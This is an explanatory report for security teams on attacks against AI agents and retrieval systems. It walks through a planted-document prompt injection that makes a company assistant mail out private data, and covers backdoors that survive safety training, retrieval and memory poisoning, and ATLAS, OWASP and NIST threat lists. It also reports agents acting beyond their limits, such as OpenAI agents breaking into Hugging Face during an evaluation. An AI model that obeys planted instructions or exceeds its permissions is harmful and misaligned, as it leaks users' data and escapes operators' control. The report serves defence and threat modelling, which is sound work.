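# Covering attacks on AI agents and retrieval systems: tool abuse, model poisoning, retrieval poisoning and data exfiltration

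## Agents, tools, retrieval and the attacks they make possible

An AI agent is a language model in a program that lets it choose and carry out actions. It acts through tools, which are functions such as sending mail, running code or querying a database. Companies connect agents to mailboxes, document stores and ticketing systems, and an attacker could use any of these connections to steer the agent or reach the data behind it. Security teams track such attacks with public lists of techniques, and check whether they have a control for each one, meaning a measure that prevents, detects or limits the attack. Doing or evaluating this check well takes some knowledge of how text moves through an agent, because most of the attacks start there.

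The running example is a company assistant that reads mail and web pages, searches 10,000 stored passages from company documents, and keeps notes between sessions. It can also send mail and open support tickets.

### The agent loop

An agent runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program combines the user's request with some surrounding text into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call with arguments. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a message for the user. The program sends the user's next request with the whole history, including earlier tool calls. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues,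 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, defines agents in much the same way.

So the model can affect the mailbox only by producing text, some of which the program turns into actions. Apart from its training, the model works only from the text it is given, which engineers call its context.

Some of that text arrives before the user types anything. For each tool, the prompt contains a name, a plain-language description and a list of arguments. Many of these definitions come from outside servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that lets agents discover and call the servers' tools. Whoever runs such a server therefore writes part of the prompt. An MCP server can also change its list of tools during a session, which Bolin mentions mainly because it slows Codex down. He also notes that the sandbox around Codex's own command-line tool does not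 cover MCP tools, which have to enforce their own limits.

Other text comes from storage. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the program searches a store for passages that match a query and gives the best matches to the model. Of the assistant's 10,000 passages, perhaps five reach the model for a given question. The selection depends on the wording of both the passages and the question, so a person who can write a passage can partly control when it is retrieved. Similarly, the assistant may write a note in March that the program puts back into the context in April.

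Vendors intend these kinds of text to carry different weight. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, summarise several vendors' documents as a ladder of authority. They caution that it is not a standard. Applied to the assistant, it looks roughly like this:

| Text in the assistant's context | Who can write it | Intended authority |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's instructions | The company's developers | High |
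| Request | The employee using the assistant | Medium |
| Tool descriptions from MCP servers | Whoever runs the server | None |
| Mail and web pages | Almost anyone | None |
| Retrieved passages | Anyone whose text gets into the store | None |
| Notes from earlier sessions | The assistant, drawing on whatever it read | None |

### Why the model mixes up instructions and data

Nothing in the model enforces that ranking. The program joins all the text into one sequence of tokens (word fragments) and adds markers showing where each part came from. The model then predicts the next token.

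Older systems had a related flaw, which engineers fixed. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the form's contents separately, so the database cannot interpret them as commands. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, which let callers operate the switches by whistling. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), from Schneier on Security, recounts that engineers fixed this by moving the signals to a separate channel. Language models have no equivalent separation. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that they may never have one, because inside the model there is "only ever 'next token'".

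Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained simple classifiers to recognise, from a model's internal activity, which role's markers surrounded a piece of text. They used identical text for every role, so the classifiers could learn only from the markers. They then ran the classifiers on a conversation about gardening, where passages of the model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with 85% probability. The figure was 83% with the markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in markers for user text, so the way the text sounded had outweighed its markers.

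The same measure predicted whether attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers found the least confusion to 70% where they found the most. This is a correlation, but a further test suggests a causal link. When the researchers reworded attacks that imitated a model's reasoning, keeping the argument but removing the style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

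*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) concludes that separating instructions from data, if engineers can achieve it at all, would stop many injections but probably not all. People often want an agent to act on what it reads. For example, an employee may ask the assistant to handle the requests in a colleague's email. Some program or model then has to find the instructions in the data and decide which ones the agent should follow.

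### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection attacks exploit this weakness. An attacker gets text into the context, and the model follows it in place of the instructions it should obey. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text in. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker who never uses the agent plants instructions in content the model will read, such as a web page or an email. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it.

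Only an employee, or someone with an employee's login, can attack the company assistant directly, but anyone with an email address can attack it indirectly. The person harmed by an indirect attack is often the user, who has done nothing unusual. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, or about one in 100,000. Any one page is therefore unlikely to contain an injection, but an attacker who has picked a target can send it one directly.

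*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people attempted 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Newer models do much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks on browser agents running Anthropic's Opus 5 failed in all 129 test scenarios. But on a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows a similar gap between tests. The model withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks in OpenAI's internal tests. On 1,810 attacks selected by Gray Swan, attackers' estimated success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for the earlier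 GPT-5.6 Sol.

A failure rate of 0.21% applies to each attempt. If attempts were independent, about 330 emails would give an attacker an even chance of at least one success, and sending that many costs almost nothing. Real attempts are not independent, because an attack that failed once will often fail again, while an attacker who learns from failures improves. The calculation still shows why it matters how many attempts a quoted rate allows.

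### Four threats

Prompt injection is a way in. What the attacker does with it, or without it, falls into four broad threats:

| Threat | What the attacker changes or gains | What it looks like on the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Tool abuse | The agent's actions | It sends mail or opens tickets for the attacker's purpose |
| Model poisoning | The model's weights | It behaves normally until a chosen phrase arrives in a mail |
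| Retrieval poisoning | The stored text the agent reads | One of the 10,000 passages contains a false answer or an instruction |
| Data exfiltration | The data the agent can reach | Mail or documents end up with an outsider |

Tool abuse does not alter the tool itself. In tool poisoning, an attacker tampers with the tool, its description or its output, so the agent can do the wrong thing even while following its user's request exactly.

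Unlike the other attacks in this section, model poisoning happens before the assistant goes into service. The attacker corrupts training data or publishes a doctored model for companies to download. The aim is usually to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which backdoors survived both a company's own further training and additional safety training, so the company cannot count on its own training to remove them.

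Attackers can poison retrieval without injecting an instruction. For example, a passage that gives the wrong bank details for a supplier does harm when the assistant repeats it accurately. Researchers have also built single documents that can be used for several different attacks once they are in a retrieval store.

In practice, these threats combine. An attack often begins with injection, proceeds through a poisoned passage or a permitted tool, and ends in data exfiltration.

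### One attack, from planted document to leaked data

Suppose an outsider sends the company a supplier handbook, and an employee files it in the folder that feeds the assistant's store. Nearly all of the handbook is genuine, but one passage about renewing contracts also includes a request for AI systems to find recent mail about prices and send it to an outside address.

1. Weeks later an employee asks the assistant how to renew a supplier contract. The search returns the five closest passages. The attacker wrote the planted one with this question in mind, and it is among them.
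2. The program adds the passages to the prompt. The model takes the planted request for part of its task.
3. The model asks for a search of the mailbox. The program runs it, and the mail about prices is now in the context.
4. The model asks to send a mail containing that text to the outside address, and the program sends it.
5. The model explains, correctly, how to renew a contract. The loop ends and the employee sees a good answer.

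The assistant had permission for every call it made, and nobody stole a password or broke any software. The employee sees only the answer unless they check the record of tool calls. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a component that uses its privileges on behalf of someone who has none. David C thinks this fault can be fixed in ordinary software, but that language models are "inherently confusable".

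The attack is worse if the planted text also gets the model to save a note, because the request can then return in later sessions even after someone deletes the handbook. An assistant that can open web pages may also leak data without a mail tool. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks in which the model requests a web address that belongs to the attacker, with the stolen data written into the address.

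Attacks of this kind have worked on commercial products. Damianakis and Psounis list EchoLeak, which extracted data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking anything.

### What a technique list is for

A technique is a catalogued way for an attacker to reach a goal. The handbook attack used at least four: poisoning a store, indirect injection, abuse of a permitted tool and exfiltration through that tool. A list names each technique, so vendors, auditors and security teams can tell whether they mean the same one. It also prompts people to consider techniques they would have missed. For example, a team that thinks of its assistant as a mail program may never have asked who can write to the assistant's notes.

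The main lists of attack techniques are ATLAS, from the US research organisation MITRE, and those from the software security foundation OWASP and from NIST. They divide the field differently, and Damianakis and Psounis find that they share little beyond the split between direct and indirect injection. Readers can therefore interpret a coverage figure, the share of listed techniques that have a control, only if they know which list it uses and what counts as a control.

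That test matters because a control for a technique may not stop it. Suppose the company adds a filter that rejects any document containing well-known attack phrases. The company now has a control for indirect injection, but the author of the handbook gets past it by rewording one sentence. David C warns against this kind of filter because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

Stronger controls can also look better than they are, depending on who tests them. When Ye and colleagues hid a plain command in a web page, it succeeded in at most 2% of attempts against every model but one. With forged reasoning added, it succeeded in 56% to 70% of attempts against every model. OpenAI tested GPT-5.1 with both human testers and GPT-Red, its automated attacker. The humans found a working attack in 13% of scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%.

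*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) points out that an injection can be present without the attack succeeding. A detector that recognises suspicious wording may raise an alarm over text the model would have ignored, and its score does not show whether the attack controlled the response.

Vassilev and colleagues judge a control by how well it withstands unforeseen attacks, and they want the people who propose a control to try to break it themselves. They add that such testing is difficult and slow, and that evaluations are less rigorous as a result. When a completed check lists a control, readers have reason to ask who attacked it, how many attempts they had and whether they could change their approach after failing.

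## Choosing among the ATLAS, OWASP and NIST lists of attacks

MITRE's ATLAS breaks attacks into the steps an attacker takes, OWASP picks the ten risks its contributors consider most serious, and NIST defines terms so that people can describe attacks consistently. ATLAS is usually the best base for a coverage check on an agent, because most of its entries are narrow enough to test one at a time. OWASP's lists are useful to check next, since they include some failures that ATLAS leaves out.

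### How ATLAS is built

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. A tactic in ATLAS is an attacker's goal, such as getting into a system or stealing data. Techniques are ways to reach that goal, and some have narrower sub-techniques. ATLAS also lists controls, which it calls mitigations, and case studies that break down an incident or demonstration into the techniques involved.

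The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, of which 14 correspond to tactics in ATT&CK. The other two are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a similar model to practise on. Many techniques, such as using stolen accounts, also link to ATT&CK, so a company that has checked its defences against ATT&CK can reuse part of that work.

The supplier handbook attack from the previous section looks like this in ATLAS:

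1. The outsider writes a passage that will match questions about renewing contracts (Retrieval Content Crafting, AML.T0066).
2. An employee files the handbook, which puts the passage into the store (RAG Poisoning, AML.T0070).
3. The model reads the passage and follows it (LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect, AML.T0051.001).
4. The assistant searches the mailbox (Data from AI Services: AI Agent Tools, AML.T0085.001).
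5. The assistant mails what it found to the outsider (Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, AML.T0086).

This gives the company several places to stop the attack. A restriction on outgoing mail would block the last step even if the injection succeeded, and a review of new documents might catch the second step. If the passage also made the assistant save a note, the team would add a sixth entry, AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (AML.T0080.000).

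MITRE labels each technique with the kinds of system it applies to: predictive AI, generative AI, agentic AI or "Enterprise", meaning ordinary company systems. Keeping only the agentic entries would drop some that matter. For example, Drive-by Compromise (AML.T0078) includes web pages that inject instructions into a visiting agent, but its only label is "Enterprise". Valid Accounts (AML.T0012), which covers stolen passwords and the keys that programs use to log in, also has only that label.

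### What MITRE added for agents

Version 5.0.0 of ATLAS, from autumn 2025, made the first large addition of material on agents. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) credits this addition to a collaboration with the security company Zenity. MITRE also renamed an older entry, LLM Plugin Compromise, to AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053), which is now the closest match for tool abuse.

Several of the new techniques involve text that stays with an agent. In context poisoning, an attacker plants instructions in the agent's memory or in a long conversation, where they continue to influence the agent's behavior. MITRE gives the example of an agent in a shared chat channel, where one person's message can change how the agent later responds to everyone else.

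Other additions concern what an agent can reach. In RAG credential harvesting (AML.T0082), an attacker uses the model to find passwords in stored documents. If one of the company's 10,000 passages comes from an old IT guide and contains a database password, anyone who can question the assistant may be able to get it without poisoning anything. Exfiltration via tool invocation covers any tool that can write data somewhere the attacker can read. An attacker could have the agent send an email, edit a shared document or update a customer record.

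MITRE's 2026 additions covered agents' tools, among other things. Zenity helped with the first of these additions, which included attacks on agents that operate web browsers. MITRE also added attacks that destroy data through an agent's tools and attacks that run up a company's bill by making its agent do needless work.

Poisoned tools now appear under several entries, which follow the tool from the attacker to the victim:

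- An attacker publishes a tool containing hidden instructions, as MITRE D3FEND's *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool* describes (AML.T0104).
- The tool enters the company through its software supply chain (AML.T0010.005).
- An employee's agent calls the tool (AML.T0011.002).
- An attacker tampers with a harmless tool that the agent already uses. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* treats this as a way to keep long-term influence over the agent (AML.T0110).

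A list of approved tools might count as a control for the first three of these, so that one control could raise a coverage figure by three entries. It would do less against the fourth, because the attacker changes a tool that was already approved.

The names can also mislead. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* defines this technique (AML.T0099) as planting content where a tool will fetch it, such as a document in a folder that the agent searches. The attack does not change the tool, so vetting tools does not prevent it. Anyone judging a completed check should make sure the team has not listed tool vetting as its control for both this attack and poisoning of the tool itself.

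The entries need rereading as well as counting, as a technique from the end of July 2026 shows. In Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003), an attacker alters the templates packaged with a model. The program uses these templates to assemble each prompt, so the attacker can insert hidden instructions without changing the model's weights. A company that verifies only the weights would miss the altered templates.

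### Why the counts disagree

MITRE counts 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques, 26 mitigations and 33 case studies in version 5.0.0. Sources disagree on later totals. *MITRE ATLAS*, an independent guide from 2026, gives 84 techniques and 32 mitigations for version 5.4.0, released in February 2026. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives the same 84 techniques for version 5.1.0, from November 2025, and says version 5.4.0 expanded the list, so at least one of them must be wrong. For the autumn 2025 release, Zenity counts 14 new techniques and sub-techniques, while MITRE's notes list 15.

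This matters because the total is the denominator of any coverage figure. A team with controls for 60 techniques would report 91% coverage against a list of 66 and 71% against a list of 84. The team should count the entries in MITRE's own data file and record the release it used. It should also keep the identifiers, because names change. For example, a check from early 2025 would list LLM Plugin Compromise but not AI Agent Tool Invocation.

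### OWASP's two lists

OWASP is best known for its list of the ten most serious flaws in web applications, and it has taken the same approach to language models and agents. Its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, published in December 2025, came from more than a year of work by its generative AI security project, with input from over 100 security researchers, practitioners and companies. Applied to the company assistant, the entries look like this:

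| OWASP entry | Example on the company assistant |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | A planted email changes what the assistant is trying to do |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | It uses its permitted mail tool to send out private data |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | It opens a restricted file for someone with no right to see it |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The company connects it to a doctored MCP server |
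| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Someone gives it a tool for running code, and an attacker's code runs there |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | A false passage or note affects its later answers |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | It accepts a forged message that seems to come from another agent |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | Its wrong ticket sets off a series of wrong actions by other systems |
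| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | An employee approves a harmful payment because its explanation sounds convincing |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | It departs from its intended job and keeps acting outside its authority |

OWASP also has an older list for language model applications in general. For the first edition, in 2023, contributors wrote up 43 possible threats and reduced them to ten through several rounds of voting. The 2025 edition includes prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, data and model poisoning, and weaknesses in retrieval stores.

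Both lists rest mainly on expert judgement. This is reasonable for a new field where few companies publish their incidents, but the risk ranked first may not be the most common. The numbering also changes between editions. LLM06 was sensitive information disclosure in 2023 and excessive agency (giving a model more power than its job requires) in 2025. A check should therefore give the edition, and anyone comparing editions should match entries by name.

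A company with an agent needs both lists, because the agentic one is written for readers who already know the general risks of language models, and focuses on what changes when a model can act. It covers prompt injection mainly as a cause of goal hijacking, and has no separate entry for leaked data.

### NIST's taxonomy and its draft successor

NIST's 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, classifies attacks by the kind of machine learning involved, the stage when the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. For example, someone who plants a backdoor acts during training, wants the model to give particular wrong outputs, and needs some influence over the training data or weights. Someone who steals data by hiding instructions in an email acts while the system is in use, wants private information, and only needs the model to read the email.

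These distinctions help when two people use the same word differently. A developer might use "poisoning" to mean corrupted training data, while the manager of a document store means a false passage in the store. They need to establish which problem they are discussing, because retraining might fix a model trained on corrupted data but would do nothing about a false passage.

The 2025 edition also introduced an index of attacks and mitigations. In a presentation, Vassilev lists several uses for it, including referring precisely to individual attacks and checking compliance automatically with software. NIST noted when it released the guidelines that they are voluntary.

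On 9 November 2026, Vassilev and colleagues published a draft successor, SP 2400-102. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agents, and it has a new index for only those attacks. Comments close on 18 December 2026, so the entries could still change. A contract or audit that needs a stable reference should use the 2025 edition for now, though a team working on agents could record the matching draft entries as well.

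The draft also uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of AI, as US federal documents have done since an order of September 2026. It changes "AI systems" in the 2025 abstract to "SI systems", but its keywords still include "artificial intelligence".

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines an SI agent in much the same way as an ordinary AI agent. The new term therefore does not mean that a system is more intelligent than people, and the company assistant would qualify. Anyone searching for federal guidance should try both terms. Searching by title also helps, because NIST moved the taxonomy from its AI 100-2 series to a new number.

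### The four threats in each list

The table matches each of the four threats to its closest entries. "Loose" means an entry covers only part of the threat or describes something related. The NIST column uses the final 2025 edition.

| Threat | ATLAS, July 2026 | OWASP agentic, 2025 | OWASP language models, 2025 | NIST, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool abuse | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02) | Loose: Excessive Agency (LLM06) | Loose: compromising connected resources |
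| Model poisoning | Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000), Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) | Loose: Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04) | Data and Model Poisoning (LLM04) | Model poisoning, backdoor poisoning |
| Retrieval poisoning | RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070) | Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) | Loose: Vector and Embedding Weaknesses (LLM08) | Loose: indirect prompt injection |
| Data exfiltration | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086), LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077) | Missing as a separate entry | Loose: Sensitive Information Disclosure (LLM02) | Loose: leaking information from user interactions |

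Some loose matches could cause a team to pick the wrong control. For example, excessive agency is a design weakness, while tool abuse is an attack. Removing tools that the assistant doesn't need would reduce its excessive agency, but an attacker could still abuse the mail tool, which it does need.

For the retrieval row, ATLAS fits better than NIST. NIST discusses poisoned knowledge bases under indirect prompt injection, which does not fit a passage that merely gives false bank details. ATLAS's entry for RAG poisoning explicitly includes false or misleading information.

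ATLAS has two entries in the exfiltration row because data can leave without an obvious tool call. In LLM Response Rendering, the model's answer contains a link to an image on the attacker's server, and the link's web address includes the stolen data. When the employee's browser or chat program loads the image, it sends that data to the attacker. A control that checks only the assistant's outgoing mail would not detect this.

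Matches also differ in breadth. Agent Goal Hijack can come through an email, a web page, a retrieved passage or a tool description, and a control that works on email may not work on the others. If the company marks the entry as covered after testing only email, three of the four routes remain untested. ATLAS has the same problem to a lesser degree, because its entry for indirect injection also covers text from many sources. A team can fix this by adding a line for each source of text its agent reads.

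### Which list suits which job

ATLAS is the best fit for threat modelling, in which a team works out how someone might attack a particular system. The team can join ATLAS techniques into sequences, like the one for the handbook, and look for steps that many sequences share. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE researchers mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight. They used the sequences to find "chokepoint techniques" that attackers rely on. A control at one of these points could interrupt several attacks, including some that the team has not thought of.

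The OWASP lists suit a developer reviewing a design. Each list has ten entries, few enough to cover in a meeting, and each entry comes with examples and advice on prevention. A developer about to connect the assistant to a second agent might never read through ATLAS, but could easily read the ten agentic entries and notice the one on communication between agents. However, reviewers can tick off all ten entries and still have little idea of what anyone tested.

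NIST's taxonomy works best for contracts, policies and comparisons between studies. If a supplier promises protection against "poisoning", the buyer can use NIST's terms to specify which kind. The taxonomy is less useful as a checklist, because it organises attacks by their properties, while a security team usually needs to know what could happen to a particular mailbox or document store.

A team extending an existing check could start with the ATLAS techniques that apply to its agent, compare them with OWASP's agentic list, and add anything missing. For the company assistant, this would probably add lines for cascading failures and for employees who trust the assistant too readily. The team could then use NIST's terms where the wording is ambiguous. It should base its coverage figure on one main list, because adding up entries from all three would count the same attack more than once.

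### Does ATLAS lag, and does it include controls?

People often object that ATLAS falls behind new attacks and that it doesn't prescribe controls. The first objection was stronger a few years ago. MITRE's update history has entries for only three months of 2024. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has since moved to monthly releases and has a new process for analysing major incidents quickly, and that a project begun in 2024 has produced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques.

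MITRE's entries can still lag behind new attacks. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported a malicious MCP server that was stealing users' email. MITRE dates its entry for victims who use a poisoned agent tool to 30 January 2026, about four months later. In the meantime, a team could have recorded the attack under AI Supply Chain Compromise, an entry from 2021, but would have had no description of how poisoned agent tools work.

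Faster releases also create work, because MITRE revises old entries as well as adding new ones. A check that was complete in June may have gaps by August. At the end of July 2026, for example, MITRE revised AI Agent Tool Invocation. The entry includes agents that open other applications through special links, which may bypass the usual request for user approval. A team that had marked this entry as covered would need to check whether its control also handles such links.

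The second objection is partly right. ATLAS does include controls. PromptRiskDB's *AI Agent Tools*, a page from a third-party copy of the ATLAS data, lists five mitigations against attackers who collect data through an agent's tools, including restrictions on the tools' permissions. But ATLAS doesn't specify a minimum set of controls that every company should adopt, and its links between mitigations and techniques don't measure how well the mitigations work.

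In May 2026, PromptRiskDB linked no mitigations to AI Agent Tool Poisoning, even though the technique's maturity label meant that attackers had already used it in a real incident. MITRE may have added some since. D3FEND, MITRE's separate catalogue of defences, also has a page for the technique, but does not yet connect it to any of the files or system components that the catalogue uses to relate attacks to defences.

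So a team should use ATLAS to decide what to defend against, but look beyond it for controls. If ATLAS has no mitigation for a technique, the team should record a gap in the guidance and keep the technique in the check, because removing it would improve the coverage figure without making the assistant any safer.

### Harm with no attacker

These lists mainly cover attacks, but an agent can also cause harm when nobody has attacked it. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to deal with a supplier's question about prices, and it sends the supplier the company's confidential price list. This was prompt injection if the assistant was following instructions an attacker had planted in text it read. If the assistant chose a bad way to answer the question, there was no attacker and most of ATLAS does not apply.

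In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA named this kind of event an "SI control incident". It occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits its operator set, or the measures that keep people in control of it. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the action. According to a footnote, actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor count as instructed, so the agencies do not treat them as the primary cause of a control incident.

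By this definition, emailing the price list outside the company could be a control incident if company policy forbids it, although people might disagree about whether one email is significant. The recorded tool calls would look the same as in an injection attack, because in both cases the assistant found a document and sent it. Investigators need the text that the model read before it acted to tell the two apart, so a company that keeps only the tool calls may never find out which one happened.

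The agencies also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

The agents' attack was a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face and, if nobody directed it, also a control incident for OpenAI. Hugging Face's defenders could use ATLAS or ATT&CK to describe the attack whether or not a person had planned it. Similarly, CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) finds that when criminals use agents on purpose, attacks become faster and more numerous but the techniques do not change.

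OWASP's Rogue Agents entry covers how agents behave after they depart from their intended function or authority, whatever the cause. An assistant that keeps leaking mail because of a poisoned note could therefore be a rogue agent under OWASP's definition without being the source of a control incident under the US agencies' definition. Two companies with identical problems could report different numbers of "rogue agent" incidents if they use different definitions.

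A coverage check should list uninstructed harm separately because it needs different tests. An injection filter cannot help when there is no injected text, and a team that tests only with planted instructions will not learn how the assistant behaves without them. Some controls work in both cases. The agencies recommend giving agents only the access they need, restricting their network connections to an approved list, and building a way to stop them quickly. If the assistant could email only approved addresses, and the supplier's was not among them, the price list would stay inside the company whether an attacker or the model's own mistake had prompted the email.

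## Deciding which techniques to cover first

A team that has listed the ATLAS techniques for its agent may have dozens to cover but time to build and test only a few controls a month. MITRE, OWASP and several research groups now record which attacks people have really used, which can help the team choose. A report of a real attack is a good reason to move a technique up the list. Some attacks on agents leave almost nothing for a victim to notice, so a lack of reports is a poor reason to move a technique down. The team also has to consider who could reach its agent and how much damage they could do.

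### MITRE's three maturity levels

Since version 5.0.0 of ATLAS, MITRE has given each technique a maturity level, which describes the evidence behind it:

- **Feasible:** researchers have made it work in an academic or research setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked on a realistic AI system, in a demonstration or an exercise where testers play the attacker.
- **Realized:** a real attacker has used it in an incident.

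In the July 2026 data, MITRE rates the main techniques for the four threats as follows:

| Threat | Demonstrated | Realized |
|---|---|---|
| Tool abuse | AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053) | None |
| Model poisoning | Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) | Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) |
| Retrieval poisoning | RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070), AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory (AML.T0080.000) | None |
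| Data exfiltration | LLM Response Rendering (AML.T0077), RAG Credential Harvesting (AML.T0082) | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) |

None of these techniques is rated only "feasible", unlike Agentic Resource Consumption (AML.T0034.002), the attack that runs up a company's bill. Direct prompt injection is rated "realized" and indirect injection is rated "demonstrated".

The labels can mislead because a parent technique can have a higher level than the sub-technique a team is worried about. Manipulate AI Model (AML.T0018) and its sub-technique for hiding malware in a model file are both realized, but its sub-technique for poisoning the weights, Poison AI Model, is only demonstrated. Entries with different levels can also overlap. Poison AI Model includes training a model on poisoned data, which is hard to distinguish from Training Data Poisoning.

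A technique's "realized" label may also rest on a different version of the attack from the one you plan to cover. Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation includes both malicious tools and legitimate tools misused by an agent under prompt injection. Koi reported a theft through a malicious MCP server, which MITRE cites elsewhere in its data, but that theft doesn't show that criminals have used prompt injection to leak data through a legitimate mail tool.

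Some labels are out of date. MITRE rates Deepfake-Assisted Phishing (AML.T0052.001) as "feasible", but the entry cites a scam that reportedly cost the engineering firm Arup $25 million. Memory poisoning is still labeled "demonstrated" in the July data, but the independent guide *MITRE ATLAS* reports that Microsoft confirmed real use in February 2026.

The ATLAS website can filter techniques by maturity, which Cunningham and Dotter present as a way to prioritise. A team that showed only realized techniques would miss indirect injection and RAG poisoning, the two techniques that start the supplier handbook attack.

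### Injections on the open web

Indirect injection is labelled "demonstrated", but two scans of the web found many people trying it outside the laboratory. Damianakis and Psounis cite both scans together. One covered 1.2 billion web addresses and found over 12,000 injections, and the other found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. The original reports counted different things, so the two figures together do not show that there were 12,000 malicious injections and that the number grew by a third.

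*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. The search found 27,860 matches, but many came from tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discussed injection. Removing those left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, spread across just 285 hosts (roughly, websites).

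Site operators themselves had written 81% of these injections, and only 220 came from a site's users, for example in comments. The researchers also sorted a larger set of 15,387 injections, which included results from two other search services, by purpose. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to identify AI bots, and 1,500 to manipulate what AI systems reported about someone's reputation. One common template was an instruction for the model to return random numbers.

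Few of the injections worked. When the researchers asked 13 models to summarise affected pages reduced to plain text, no model followed the injection more than 8% of the time. When the pages kept more of their structure, the rate was about 1% or lower.

The 32% comes from Google's *AI threats in the wild*. Google's researchers also searched Common Crawl for well-known phrases, then used Google's Gemini model to judge the intent of each match, and people reviewed the results. The researchers counted pranks, search-engine promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away separately, so the 32% covers only injections meant to steal data or do damage, such as deleting a user's files.

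Google gives no totals, so the number could have risen from 25 to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Google also says that each monthly snapshot holds 2 to 3 billion pages and doesn't mention adjusting for the difference, so part of the rise could come from a larger snapshot. Most of the malicious injections were crude, and Google's example of data theft was a site author's experiment.

Both scans would miss an attacker who avoided the usual phrases, and neither covered email or private documents. They show that people are writing injections, and Google's suggests that more of them are malicious. But they are little help in estimating how many will reach the company assistant's mailbox, where an attacker can choose the target.

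### How incidents entered OWASP's ranking

OWASP published a new edition of its list of risks for language model applications in 2026, and for the first time it checked the experts' ranking against a record of incidents. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, then built classifiers to process them. Of those records, 6,639 had enough detail to sort. Steve Wilson, the project's co-chair, said this was the first time in three years that there had been enough data to affect the decisions.

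Two risks rose noticeably. Excessive agency went from sixth to third. In the OWASP (2026) announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity says this is the risk on which expert opinion and the incident record match most clearly. Zenity sells security for agents and supports the project, so it has an interest in that conclusion, though the conclusion is plausible. Misinformation went from ninth to seventh. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP lists misinformation among the top risks by number of incidents.

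That headline also gives an idea of how much the ranking still depends on judgement. Prompt injection kept first place with few incidents, while misinformation, which had many, came only seventh. A ranking by incident counts alone would look quite different, so the data seem to have adjusted the experts' order without replacing it.

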